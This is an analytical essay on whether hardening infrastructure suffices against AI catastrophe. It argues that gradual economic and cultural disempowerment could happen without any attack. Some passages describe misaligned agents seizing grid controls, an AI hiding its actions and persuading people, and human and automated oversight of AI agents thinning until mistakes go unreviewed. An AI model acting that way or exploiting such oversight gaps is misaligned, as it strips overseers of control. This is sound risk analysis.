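# Gradual economic and cultural displacement by AI as a counterexample to infrastructure hardening

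## What is infrastructure hardening, and what would count as a counterexample?

Infrastructure hardening means making the physical and digital systems a society depends on harder to attack or misuse, and making weapons harder to obtain. Governments and utilities did this long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence, with fences around substations, guards at nuclear sites and firewalls in front of bank computers. More recently, people have also proposed it as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. They can identify and protect a power station even though nobody can guarantee how every AI system will behave or what every user will ask of one.

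A critic can accept all of this and still object that people might lose control of their future even if every defence held, because they could hand over work, decisions and culture step by step until nothing important depended on them. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. The strength of the objection depends on what hardening is supposed to achieve.

### Two cases

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as electricity, water, hospitals and communications, whose failure would soon stop most other things from working. Electricity grid operators, for example, have to balance supply and demand second by second, using control software that can start generators and open or close circuit breakers across a region. Someone who got into that software could cause a blackout, and water pumps, phone masts and hospitals would then fail as their backup power ran out. Hardening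 a grid includes separating the control network from the internet, holding spare transformers, and employing people who can run the system by hand.

Much of this work remains to be done. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list power grids, schools, hospitals and small government agencies as under-defended. They want friendly experts to attack these systems with AI tools and find weaknesses before hostile attackers do, a practice known as red-teaming. They also want bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products.

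Biologists who need a stretch of DNA often order it from a company. A company that screens its DNA orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, and checks who the customer is, before it ships anything. Screening restricts access to a weapon, which is why the definition of hardening has to include weapons as well as infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening because a biological attack has many physical stages, which require materials, specialised equipment and hands-on laboratory skill. AI may make it easier to read up on the science, but an attacker still has to get the DNA from somebody.

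An endpoint is where a chain of events does its large-scale harm, such as a power grid, a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal. A defense can be at the endpoint, like a locked control room, or a few steps before it, like screening. The difference hardly matters to the argument, as long as the chain has to get past the defense to do harm.

### Defending without knowing the cause

An AI catastrophe might start with misuse, an accident, or misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, and an accident is when a system fails unintentionally. A misaligned system acts against what its developer or user intended, even though nobody wished any harm and nothing broke. Misalignment matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps, without a person approving each step.

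Suppose each of these goes wrong at the same power station. A criminal gang directs an agent to break into the controls, the utility's own software misreads a sensor and issues a bad command, or a misaligned agent takes over the controls because that helps it finish an unrelated task. A protective relay that blocks any attempt to connect a generator out of step with the grid works the same way in all three cases, and the engineer who installed it did not need to know which one to expect. The case for hardening is that great harm may be possible in only a few places, which engineers can protect without settling the arguments about its many possible causes.

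Narayanan and Kapoor came to this position partly because they think the obvious alternative, training models to refuse misuse, does not work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that developers cannot do this reliably because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model does not have. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks an employee into giving up a password. A fraudster and a marketing department both ask the model for a persuasive email, and their requests look alike. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training do work against phishing. People developed these defenses against human criminals, and none of them requires changing the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same downstream measures, including "hardening critical infrastructure", "will also serve as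 protection against potential misalignment risks".

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point to early internet worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, automating tests, paying for bug reports and patching faster. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. They concede that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they expect a difficult period with AI too. But the alternative, keeping dangerous models out of circulation, depends on a single point of control. Openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction gains a little time at most, which defenders should use.

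Infrastructure hardening assumes that defenders have identified the places where harm could occur, and the rest of the dispute depends on this assumption. Defences that would stop a harm regardless of its cause or motive don't help if it occurs somewhere nobody thought to protect.

### Who claims what

The sufficiency claim is that securing the endpoints would prevent AI catastrophe whatever its cause. The more cautious usefulness claim is only that securing the endpoints lowers the total risk. Nobody prominent seems to defend the sufficiency claim outright. Several people strongly defend the usefulness claim, and a few of their arguments come close enough to sufficiency that it is worth checking exactly what these people are claiming.

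The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, started from possible catastrophes and asked which of them could kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the 2025 study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

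An AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people live too far apart for the blasts to reach them all and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Pathogens look more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of germs could probably approach total lethality, and the AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger industrial greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make every year.

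Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. The strongest form of the hardening argument follows from this, since a defender who reliably denies the AI control of those physical systems need not worry about the other three. Vermeer claims only that hardening is useful. He recommends fewer warheads, restrictions on the gases and better pandemic surveillance as ways to lessen the risk, "whether from AI or some other cause", and he also wants research on AI safety.

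The claim is also only about extinction. The RAND team decided at the outset that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was "not enough" for its purposes. That is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but it means the team's three routes don't cover every way things could go irreversibly wrong. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, points out a related weakness. The Observatory argues that once people have lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to carry out any plan by quite ordinary means. If that is right, the RAND team carefully examined the last stage but left out the loss of control, which decides the outcome.

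Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has the most ambitious programme of defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". One of his proposals is to make owners liable for any catastrophe an AI causes by hacking their equipment, so that everyone who runs a computer or a laboratory has a reason to secure it.

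He quantified the idea later that year in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills most of humanity in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. He estimates that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate notice to the infected by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of eighteen, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The figures are rough, and he calls the whole argument speculative. But it does not require perfect defenses, because an AI that already held a comfortable position would have reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail in part.

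Buterin attaches three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them. Second, it must not be able to hack everybody's defences at once. Third, it must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defence. This last condition depends on people's will and judgement, which measures such as air filtering cannot supply. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that in the scenario all the best AI systems belong to one coalition. Those systems would design the defences, so they could withhold them or supply bad ones.

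Buterin does not say that his defences would be enough. He still wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, and he supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. For human disempowerment, he proposes a remedy very different from securing infrastructure such as a power grid. He wants people to build AI as tools today and, over time, couple it closely to human brains.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to claiming that hardening is sufficient, by combining two separate judgements. They hold that the "primary defense" against misalignment lies downstream. They also judge that the slower harms no such defence would catch, including mass job losses in some occupations, concentrated power, a weaker free press and democratic backsliding, are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. If both judgements are right, little existential risk seems to remain once the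 endpoints are secure. But the second judgement rests on their forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people will stay in charge while it does, not on hardening. They still want to address the slower harms through resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their idea of resilience includes protecting the press and fair labour markets, so it is much wider than hardening.

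Funding and official attention have followed the usefulness claim. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now directs work on resilience at the company's nonprofit foundation, set out his plans in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026). The foundation has worked on more than $130 million in grants, with biological and cyber defences among its first four areas. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's first team believed making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now regards as only part of what is needed. In an interview for Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, he said that even the safest models would not "solve the problem of jobs". The foundation funds work on jobs under a separate programme.

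Expert bodies take a similar view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that governments strengthen critical infrastructure, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also recommends layered safeguards on the AI systems themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists societal resilience as one of four research areas, along with risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control.

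### The test

The sufficiency claim is worth refuting even if nobody defends it, because the usefulness claim leaves open how much risk remains after hardening. A government could spend heavily on hardening grids and laboratories and truthfully report that the risk had fallen, without knowing whether it had dealt with nearly all of the problem or half of it.

Let E be the probability of an existential catastrophe that runs through some endpoint, and N the probability of one that runs through none, so that the total risk is E + N. Hardening reduces E. The usefulness claim is true if hardening lowers E by more than it raises N. The sufficiency claim is much stronger. It requires that hardening can bring E close to zero and that N was close to zero all along. Suppose, with invented figures, that E is 8 per cent and N is 2 per cent. Defences that stop three quarters of the attacks would cut the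 total risk from 10 per cent to 4, a large improvement, but N would then make up half of the remaining risk, and further hardening could not reduce it.

A counterexample must therefore be plausible, lead to a catastrophe of comparable gravity, and do so without attacking any endpoint.

Existential catastrophe is the usual standard for how grave a harm must be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They use the last term to mean that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may stay alive and prosperous. Avoiding one of these outcomes does not mean avoiding the others, so the RAND findings on extinction cannot settle the question of disempowerment.

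Permanence is the most important part of that definition. Mass unemployment that lasted a generation would be terrible, but it would not qualify if people could still vote, organise and change course afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines does not qualify by itself either, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines and the means to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor would challenge a proposed counterexample on permanence, because they accept that slow social damage is likely but doubt that it becomes irreversible.

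The path must also be plausible, not just free of contradictions. Every step needs a mechanism that could operate in practice, and evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. For example, evidence that AI can do a clerk's job does not show that clerks would then lose their political influence, so that claim needs a separate argument.

Last, the path must avoid endpoints throughout. Suppose a society drifts into dependence on AI for thirty years and then perishes because a faction seizes the nuclear arsenal. The drift may explain why the faction succeeded, but a well-guarded arsenal would have prevented the catastrophe, so the case supports hardening. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described an "accumulative" existential risk, in which smaller AI-induced harms pile up until society gives way. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Kasirzadeh's account still depends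 to a large extent on people such as cyberattackers, and to that extent better defences would interrupt it. The clearest way to apply the condition is to suppose that every endpoint stays perfectly secure throughout and ask whether the catastrophe still happens.

A counterexample could involve no malicious person or AI, only systems that do what their owners asked. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

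If gradual disempowerment meets these conditions, the sufficiency claim is false, because a single good counterexample disproves a claim about all causes. The usefulness claim would be unaffected, and the case for screening DNA orders would be just as strong. If instead every credible version of gradual disempowerment requires a captured grid or a stolen weapon, it is one more reason to guard grids and weapons.

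## What is the argument that people could lose power without an attack?

People could lose power without an attack only if institutions stopped serving them while everything kept running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. The six researchers, including the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud, put it online in January. In July they published a version titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It was a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

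The argument is that companies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. If AI systems can provide work, thinking and even companionship better or more cheaply than people do, institutions lose that reason to serve people.

### Why anyone can buy a coffee

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own gain. None of them needs to care about the customer, as long as the customer has money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. If that pay stopped, the farms and ships would still exist, but nobody would have a commercial reason to send coffee to that customer.

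People who dislike how the coffee company treats its growers can also try to change its behaviour. Customers can boycott it, staff can strike, and voters can elect a government that regulates it. These are forms of explicit control, the deliberate steering of institutions. The company's need for workers and buyers is a source of implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve the people they cannot run without. Nobody has to organise it or even notice it. "Alignment" usually refers to AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues use the word for any system that gives people what they want, without claiming that the system is just.

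They think implicit alignment is the main reason the economy serves people, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output and pay for work about 60 per cent, so people are both the main customers and the main suppliers. Explicit control also depends on people having these roles. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a boycott hurts a company that needs customers, but neither would hurt a firm that used AI labour and sold to other automated firms.

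The same holds outside the economy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in six steps. The first two describe the present, the next three describe what AI would change, and the last is the conclusion.

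1. Large systems such as governments and economies shape the future, and they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. The claim would be false if institutions served people automatically, which is hard to believe after the confiscations and genocides of the past. It would also be false if people had no real influence to lose. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to the paper, asked when humans were ever in control. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answers that no single body was in control, but that people's preferences and decisions together did more than anything else to shape events.

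2. Explicit control and implicit alignment are what keep these systems serving people. The claim fails if something else does the job too. Concern for others is a candidate, since small children have no votes and do no paid work, yet most states protect them. But the adults who insist on this do have votes and jobs, so the example doesn't show what would happen if no human had any leverage.

3. If the systems rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want. Someone could reject this by showing that explicit control can stand alone, so that a vote counts for just as much when the government needs nothing else from the voter.

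4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. A factory owner may save money by dumping waste, but a manager may refuse or a worker may call a newspaper. An AI with instructions to cut costs may do neither. This step is wrong if AI helps inspectors more than it helps polluters.

5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. The links would have to be mostly corrective for this to be false. For example, job losses might anger voters, who would then elect a government that taxes and regulates the companies responsible.

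6. If the systems drift far enough, and drift together, people will probably become disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. That would be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion fails if the drift levels off somewhere tolerable, or if people can still reverse it at a late stage.

The list leaves out the premise, stated in Kulveit and colleagues' summary, that AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role. If that premise were false, institutions would still need people and the process would stall early. Zvi would add another premise, that people will increasingly set AI systems up to act on their own because anyone who insists on supervising them will lose to someone who doesn't. He thinks Cowen missed the point by assuming that humans will own every AI and therefore control it.

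The wording also gets stronger, from the premise that institutions *might* drift when they lose human participation to the conclusion that disempowerment is *likely*. Most of the extra confidence has to come from the claim that the systems make one another worse.

### Rich and powerless, or just powerless

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. They might live on shares, state payments or a universal basic income, and economic growth could make them richer than they are today. Meanwhile, AI systems would control more and more decisions and resources. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws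 to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

The argument includes a comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have better tools and a wider reach than ever, and in some ways their cultures are more vibrant than before. But these cultures are marginal within the states that now surround them. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position, flourishing but with little effect on what happens.

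In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and companies that can earn more from them by using AI may outbid people for them. Food and housing could then become unaffordable even as the economy grew quickly and entertainment cost almost nothing. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because serving other customers paid better. A government that no longer needed its citizens could treat them as a nuisance to manage. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence.

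Absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Whether relative disempowerment would be one is more debatable, because people might be content. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about how well people live may disagree. But people's comfort would be insecure, because without influence they could not defend their incomes if the institutions paying them changed their policies.

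People could therefore lose their last realistic chance to change course long before anyone suffers, while daily life still looks normal. Davidad, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, expects an irrecoverable loss of control years before any extinction, partly because robotics is difficult.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might not check one another

People normally expect these systems to restrain each other. Governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and companies that offend public taste lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these restraints will be enough.

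First, one system's influence on another can work against human values as easily as it can support them. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. States have used their control of information to justify seizing their citizens' property. If automation made AI companies very rich, they could use the money to weaken the rules on replacing workers and to persuade the public that replacing them was a good thing.

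Second, using one system to repair another may only shift the burden. Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government raises 80 billion a year by taxing what people earn and 20 billion by taxing companies. A general strike would soon cut off most of its revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Then AI takes over most jobs. The government sensibly responds by taxing the companies that run the AI systems and paying every household an income.

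Now 90 billion comes from companies and 10 billion from people's earnings. A general strike would hardly affect the budget, while the government could ruin any household by stopping payments to it. Citizens have money again, but where they once had some economic leverage over the state, the state now has leverage over them. States that live on oil revenue have a milder form of the same problem. Redistribution makes the economy serve people, but it depends on the state continuing to serve them when it has less reason to do so.

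People would be worse off with no income, so this isn't an argument against redistribution. The argument also depends on how much a government's need for tax revenue protects citizens. Zvi doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. Retired people are an awkward case for the argument, because many live mainly on state pensions and politicians court them anyway. But they vote in countries whose governments still need workers, officials and soldiers, so their influence today can't show how much influence voters would have if governments needed none of those people.

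Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture. If a state regulates AI-generated media to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they hear and believe. Giving citizens more direct power over the state could prevent this, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI-driven media had on their opinions.

Third, the same incentives act on every system. Companies will adopt AI because their competitors do, governments because rival governments do, and individuals because they find it useful or pleasant. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and states already compete over AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Checks work best when those doing the checking have different interests from those they check, but a government that ought to slow AI companies down may be counting on them to beat another country.

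The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that would restrain it. Because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider some corrections, and they use the redistribution case to try to show how one could fail. That is much easier than showing that corrections usually fail, and they have not measured the pressures on either side, so their fifth claim is plausible but not established.

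### Earlier versions

Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a classification of existential risks. He included slow catastrophes, which he called whimpers. In one of them, evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom wrote that this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether it became inevitable.

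In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, for instance, so a powerful system for reducing reported crimes might leave people less safe. Many such mismatches could add up to a slow catastrophe. Christiano also warned that training can produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until the system they dominate suddenly breaks down. The 2025 paper describes him as thinking that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but a reader objected to this summary and Duvenaud agreed to fix it.

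The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a scenario called the "production web" in a 2023 survey of large-scale risks from AI. A company automates its management to act faster, and then prefers to trade with other automated companies because they also act faster. Companies with human managers lose business. Eventually the automated companies supply one another, with no human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and in time they damage it. Critch and Russell thought regulators could prevent this with enough foresight and coordination. In Critch's personal judgement a year later, there was a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

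The production web shows how one part of society, business, could stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea to culture and the state, and identified the loss of implicit alignment as the common cause. They also explained why people might fail to use one system to repair another. Their version does not require Christiano's influence-seeking patterns, because people and institutions following ordinary incentives could be enough.

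### What if every AI served its own user?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a serious objection to the paper on LessWrong. If engineers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their own users want, and these systems cost little more and work nearly as well as unreliable ones, it is difficult to see how everybody could lose power. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it.

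A shareholder, for example, could ask her AI whether a plan to automate the company's board would leave shareholders with no say. If so, she could vote against it. A minister could ask the same about a new law. Neither would need to persuade the whole world to cooperate, because self-interest would be enough. AI systems might do all the work, and their owners might not understand how, but the owners would still decide how to spend the profits. Shareholders in large companies are already in much the same position. Power could become very unequal, but some humans would still have it.

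The objection depends on the condition about cost. If reliable systems were much slower or more expensive, companies that used unreliable ones would outcompete those that used reliable ones.

Duvenaud concedes there is a chance Greenblatt is right, but replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each party does better by not doing so. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or the more sophisticated ones might race to commit themselves to threats while the weaker states refused a complicated power-sharing agreement because they feared they would eventually lose power under it. Duvenaud is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone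 gets smarter together. If coordination turns out to be difficult, people might foresee the outcome and still fail to prevent it.

He also offers an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, while other people, companies and governments in the city pursue their own growth. The representatives cannot always earn as much as people who work for themselves, so the monkeys gradually become a poor and unimportant constituency. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

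The analogy is a weak answer to Greenblatt's objection. The monkeys lose because many powerful humans do not work for any monkey, whereas the objection supposes that the powerful AI systems all work for somebody. The arms race example has a similar weakness, since the race might end in war or in victory for one state, and neither would mean that humans had lost power to machines.

Duvenaud's argument is stronger when the user is an organisation. He imagines a government that adopts an AI slightly more capable than any person. Factions argue over whether the AI's written principles should favour world peace or the national interest, and the result is a muddled mixture. Later the factions compete to edit the principles, until the AI mainly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginal. The AI may have followed its instructions throughout. Kulveit and colleagues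 argue more generally that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its local goals.

Researchers have done a little experimental work on how serving one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simple simulated worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while others are present. Even without any malicious purpose, the assistant could leave a bystander with less influence over what happened, depending on its behavior and the layout of the world. This supports the worry that loyalty to a user is not enough to protect everyone else, but it doesn't show that all users together would lose power.

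The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* draws a similar conclusion about the whole theory. It argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people, so gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at those two risks rather than an important separate risk.

If this objection is right, the theory is less original, but the sufficiency claim would still fail. Misaligned systems could gain influence because companies kept giving them work, without ever attacking a power grid. A few owners could also come to control almost everything without seizing a weapon, leaving nearly everyone else permanently powerless even though humanity as a whole had not lost control. The objection is strongest against the boldest version of the argument, in which every AI behaves well, loyal systems are cheap, and all humans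 lose power anyway. Nobody has yet convincingly explained how that would happen.

### How international reports treat it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active from passive loss of control. It is active when AI systems undermine the people who are supposed to control them, and passive when people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they lose control without any system resisting them. Gradual disempowerment is passive, but the report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote explains this and says that similar scenarios are "partly discussed" in a later section on human autonomy.

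The autonomy section is largely about individuals. It reviews evidence on whether people who rely on AI lose skills, trust automated advice too readily or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. These problems affect how well a person makes decisions, but they don't determine whether a company or government still needs that person. The section on jobs covers the shift of income from workers to owners, but treats it as a cause of inequality.

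Defenders also have many more ways to prevent active loss of control. According to the report, the danger depends partly on what the AI can reach, what it has permission to do, and how critical the surrounding systems (such as energy grids) are. A utility can restrict all of these. Passive loss of control is harder to restrict this way because people grant the access and permissions themselves and are usually pleased with the results.

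Chin and colleagues find the same emphasis in the wider literature, where loss of control usually means that AI systems have escaped human control or oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include passively ceding control if there is no clear path to regaining it. It cites Kulveit and colleagues on how AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It recommends research on how this could happen, and discussion among scientists and policymakers about how people can keep meaningful control of their institutions.

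## How does delegation add up when each step looks sensible?

Few people would agree to give an AI system control of an insurance company or a ministry all at once. Delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle, usually happens in smaller steps. Each step can be a good decision on the evidence available at the time, but together the steps may lead to an outcome that the people who took them would never have chosen.

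### From advice to action

Take an imaginary home insurer, where a claims handler reads each claim, decides what to pay and writes to the customer.

At first the AI system only reads the file and suggests that the policy covers the burst pipe. The handler still makes the decision and writes the letter, so a bad suggestion does very little harm.

Next, the system drafts the letters. The handler opens a finished letter with an amount already in it, corrects it if necessary and sends it. This might save her twenty minutes a claim, but she now starts from the system's answer instead of her own, and only thinks the claim through if something looks wrong.

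Then the system acts with approval. It prepares the letter, the payment and the entry in the records, and the handler releases all three with one click. Customers get their money sooner, and the office can handle far more claims.

Finally, the system pays after 24 hours unless a handler objects. The handlers have approved almost everything for months, so waiting for their approval seems pointless.

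Paying by default changes what happens when nobody does anything. While payments wait for approval, a handler who is off sick for a week causes a backlog, and customers complain. Once payments go out automatically, the same absence leaves that week's payments unchecked, and the office looks as efficient as ever.

Each step also produces the evidence for the next one. Suppose the handlers send 97 per cent of the drafts unchanged. Their manager reasonably concludes that the system is accurate, and it may well be. But she would see the same figure if the handlers had stopped reading carefully. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may make people pay less attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The manager could find out which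 explanation is right by having someone decide a sample of claims without seeing the drafts, but that is slow and is the work she bought the system to avoid.

### How far companies have gone

Many large companies seem to be around the drafting stage. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes what a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) learned about early uses of generative AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers held dozens of interviews at more than twenty companies, mainly in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They also held meetings with representatives of more than fifty organisations.

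At these companies, workers were moving from doing a task to supervising it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, tried a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The investment firm MFS explored software that would write first drafts of proposals to new clients. Lawyers elsewhere reviewed contract clauses that an AI tool had picked out of a large set of documents.

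The companies were handing over tasks rather than whole jobs, and the researchers did not find significant layoffs. Some companies deliberately stopped early. One technology firm let a language model sort customers' questions but used an older, more rigid program to send the replies, because nobody could predict exactly what the model would write. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have considerable freedom in how they use these tools, which counts against the idea that each stage leads automatically to the next.

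Their sample consists mostly of big, established companies, though, and the interviewers often spoke to managers instead of the staff whose work was changing. AI agents only came up near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah also found that some AI features arrived in software the companies already used, so neither the companies nor their workers had chosen to adopt them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone much further, by its own account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a sequence much like the imaginary insurer's. Staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before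 February 2025.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none of it was fully autonomous.

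These figures are self-reported, and there is no agreed method for producing them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. An AI developer also has unusually willing staff and a commercial interest in showing what its product can do. The index is some evidence of how quickly an enthusiastic organisation can move through the stages, but poor evidence of how quickly a hospital or an insurer will.

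### Ten hours a week

People can lose oversight of a system even if nobody decides to reduce that oversight. Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review an AI system's decisions and spends six minutes on each, so it can check 100 a week. At first the system makes exactly 100 decisions a week, and the team checks them all. The number of decisions then doubles every quarter.

| Time | Decisions a week | Reviewed | Share reviewed |
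|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 months | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 6 months | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 9 months | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 1,600 | 100 | 6.25% |

After *q* quarters the team reviews 1/2^*q* of the decisions, or about 6 per cent after a year. Nobody voted to end review, and the team works as hard as it did at the start. Its weekly report still covers 100 reviewed decisions.

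The company could keep checking everything by paying for 160 hours of review a week, or four full-time reviewers. It could also tell the team to review all 1,600 decisions in its ten hours, which leaves about 22 seconds for each. Every decision would then have a person's approval on record, which would satisfy a law requiring human approval, but there would be hardly any actual review.

A sensible team would pick out the riskiest cases instead. Suppose 16 of the 1,600 decisions are seriously wrong. If the team checks 100 at random, it will find one of them on average. If a good filter puts all 16 among the 100 the team checks, it will find every one, even though 94 per cent of decisions go unreviewed. A falling share of reviewed decisions therefore doesn't prove that people have lost control.

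But the team now depends on the filter. At this volume the filter will probably be another AI system, and if it has the same blind spots as the system making the decisions, the worst mistakes may never reach a person. The team could test the filter by spending one of its ten hours on decisions chosen at random. That would cover ten decisions a week and find a serious mistake about once every ten weeks, which is slow if the system is changing every month.

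Anthropic monitors its own agents in roughly this way. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week went to people.

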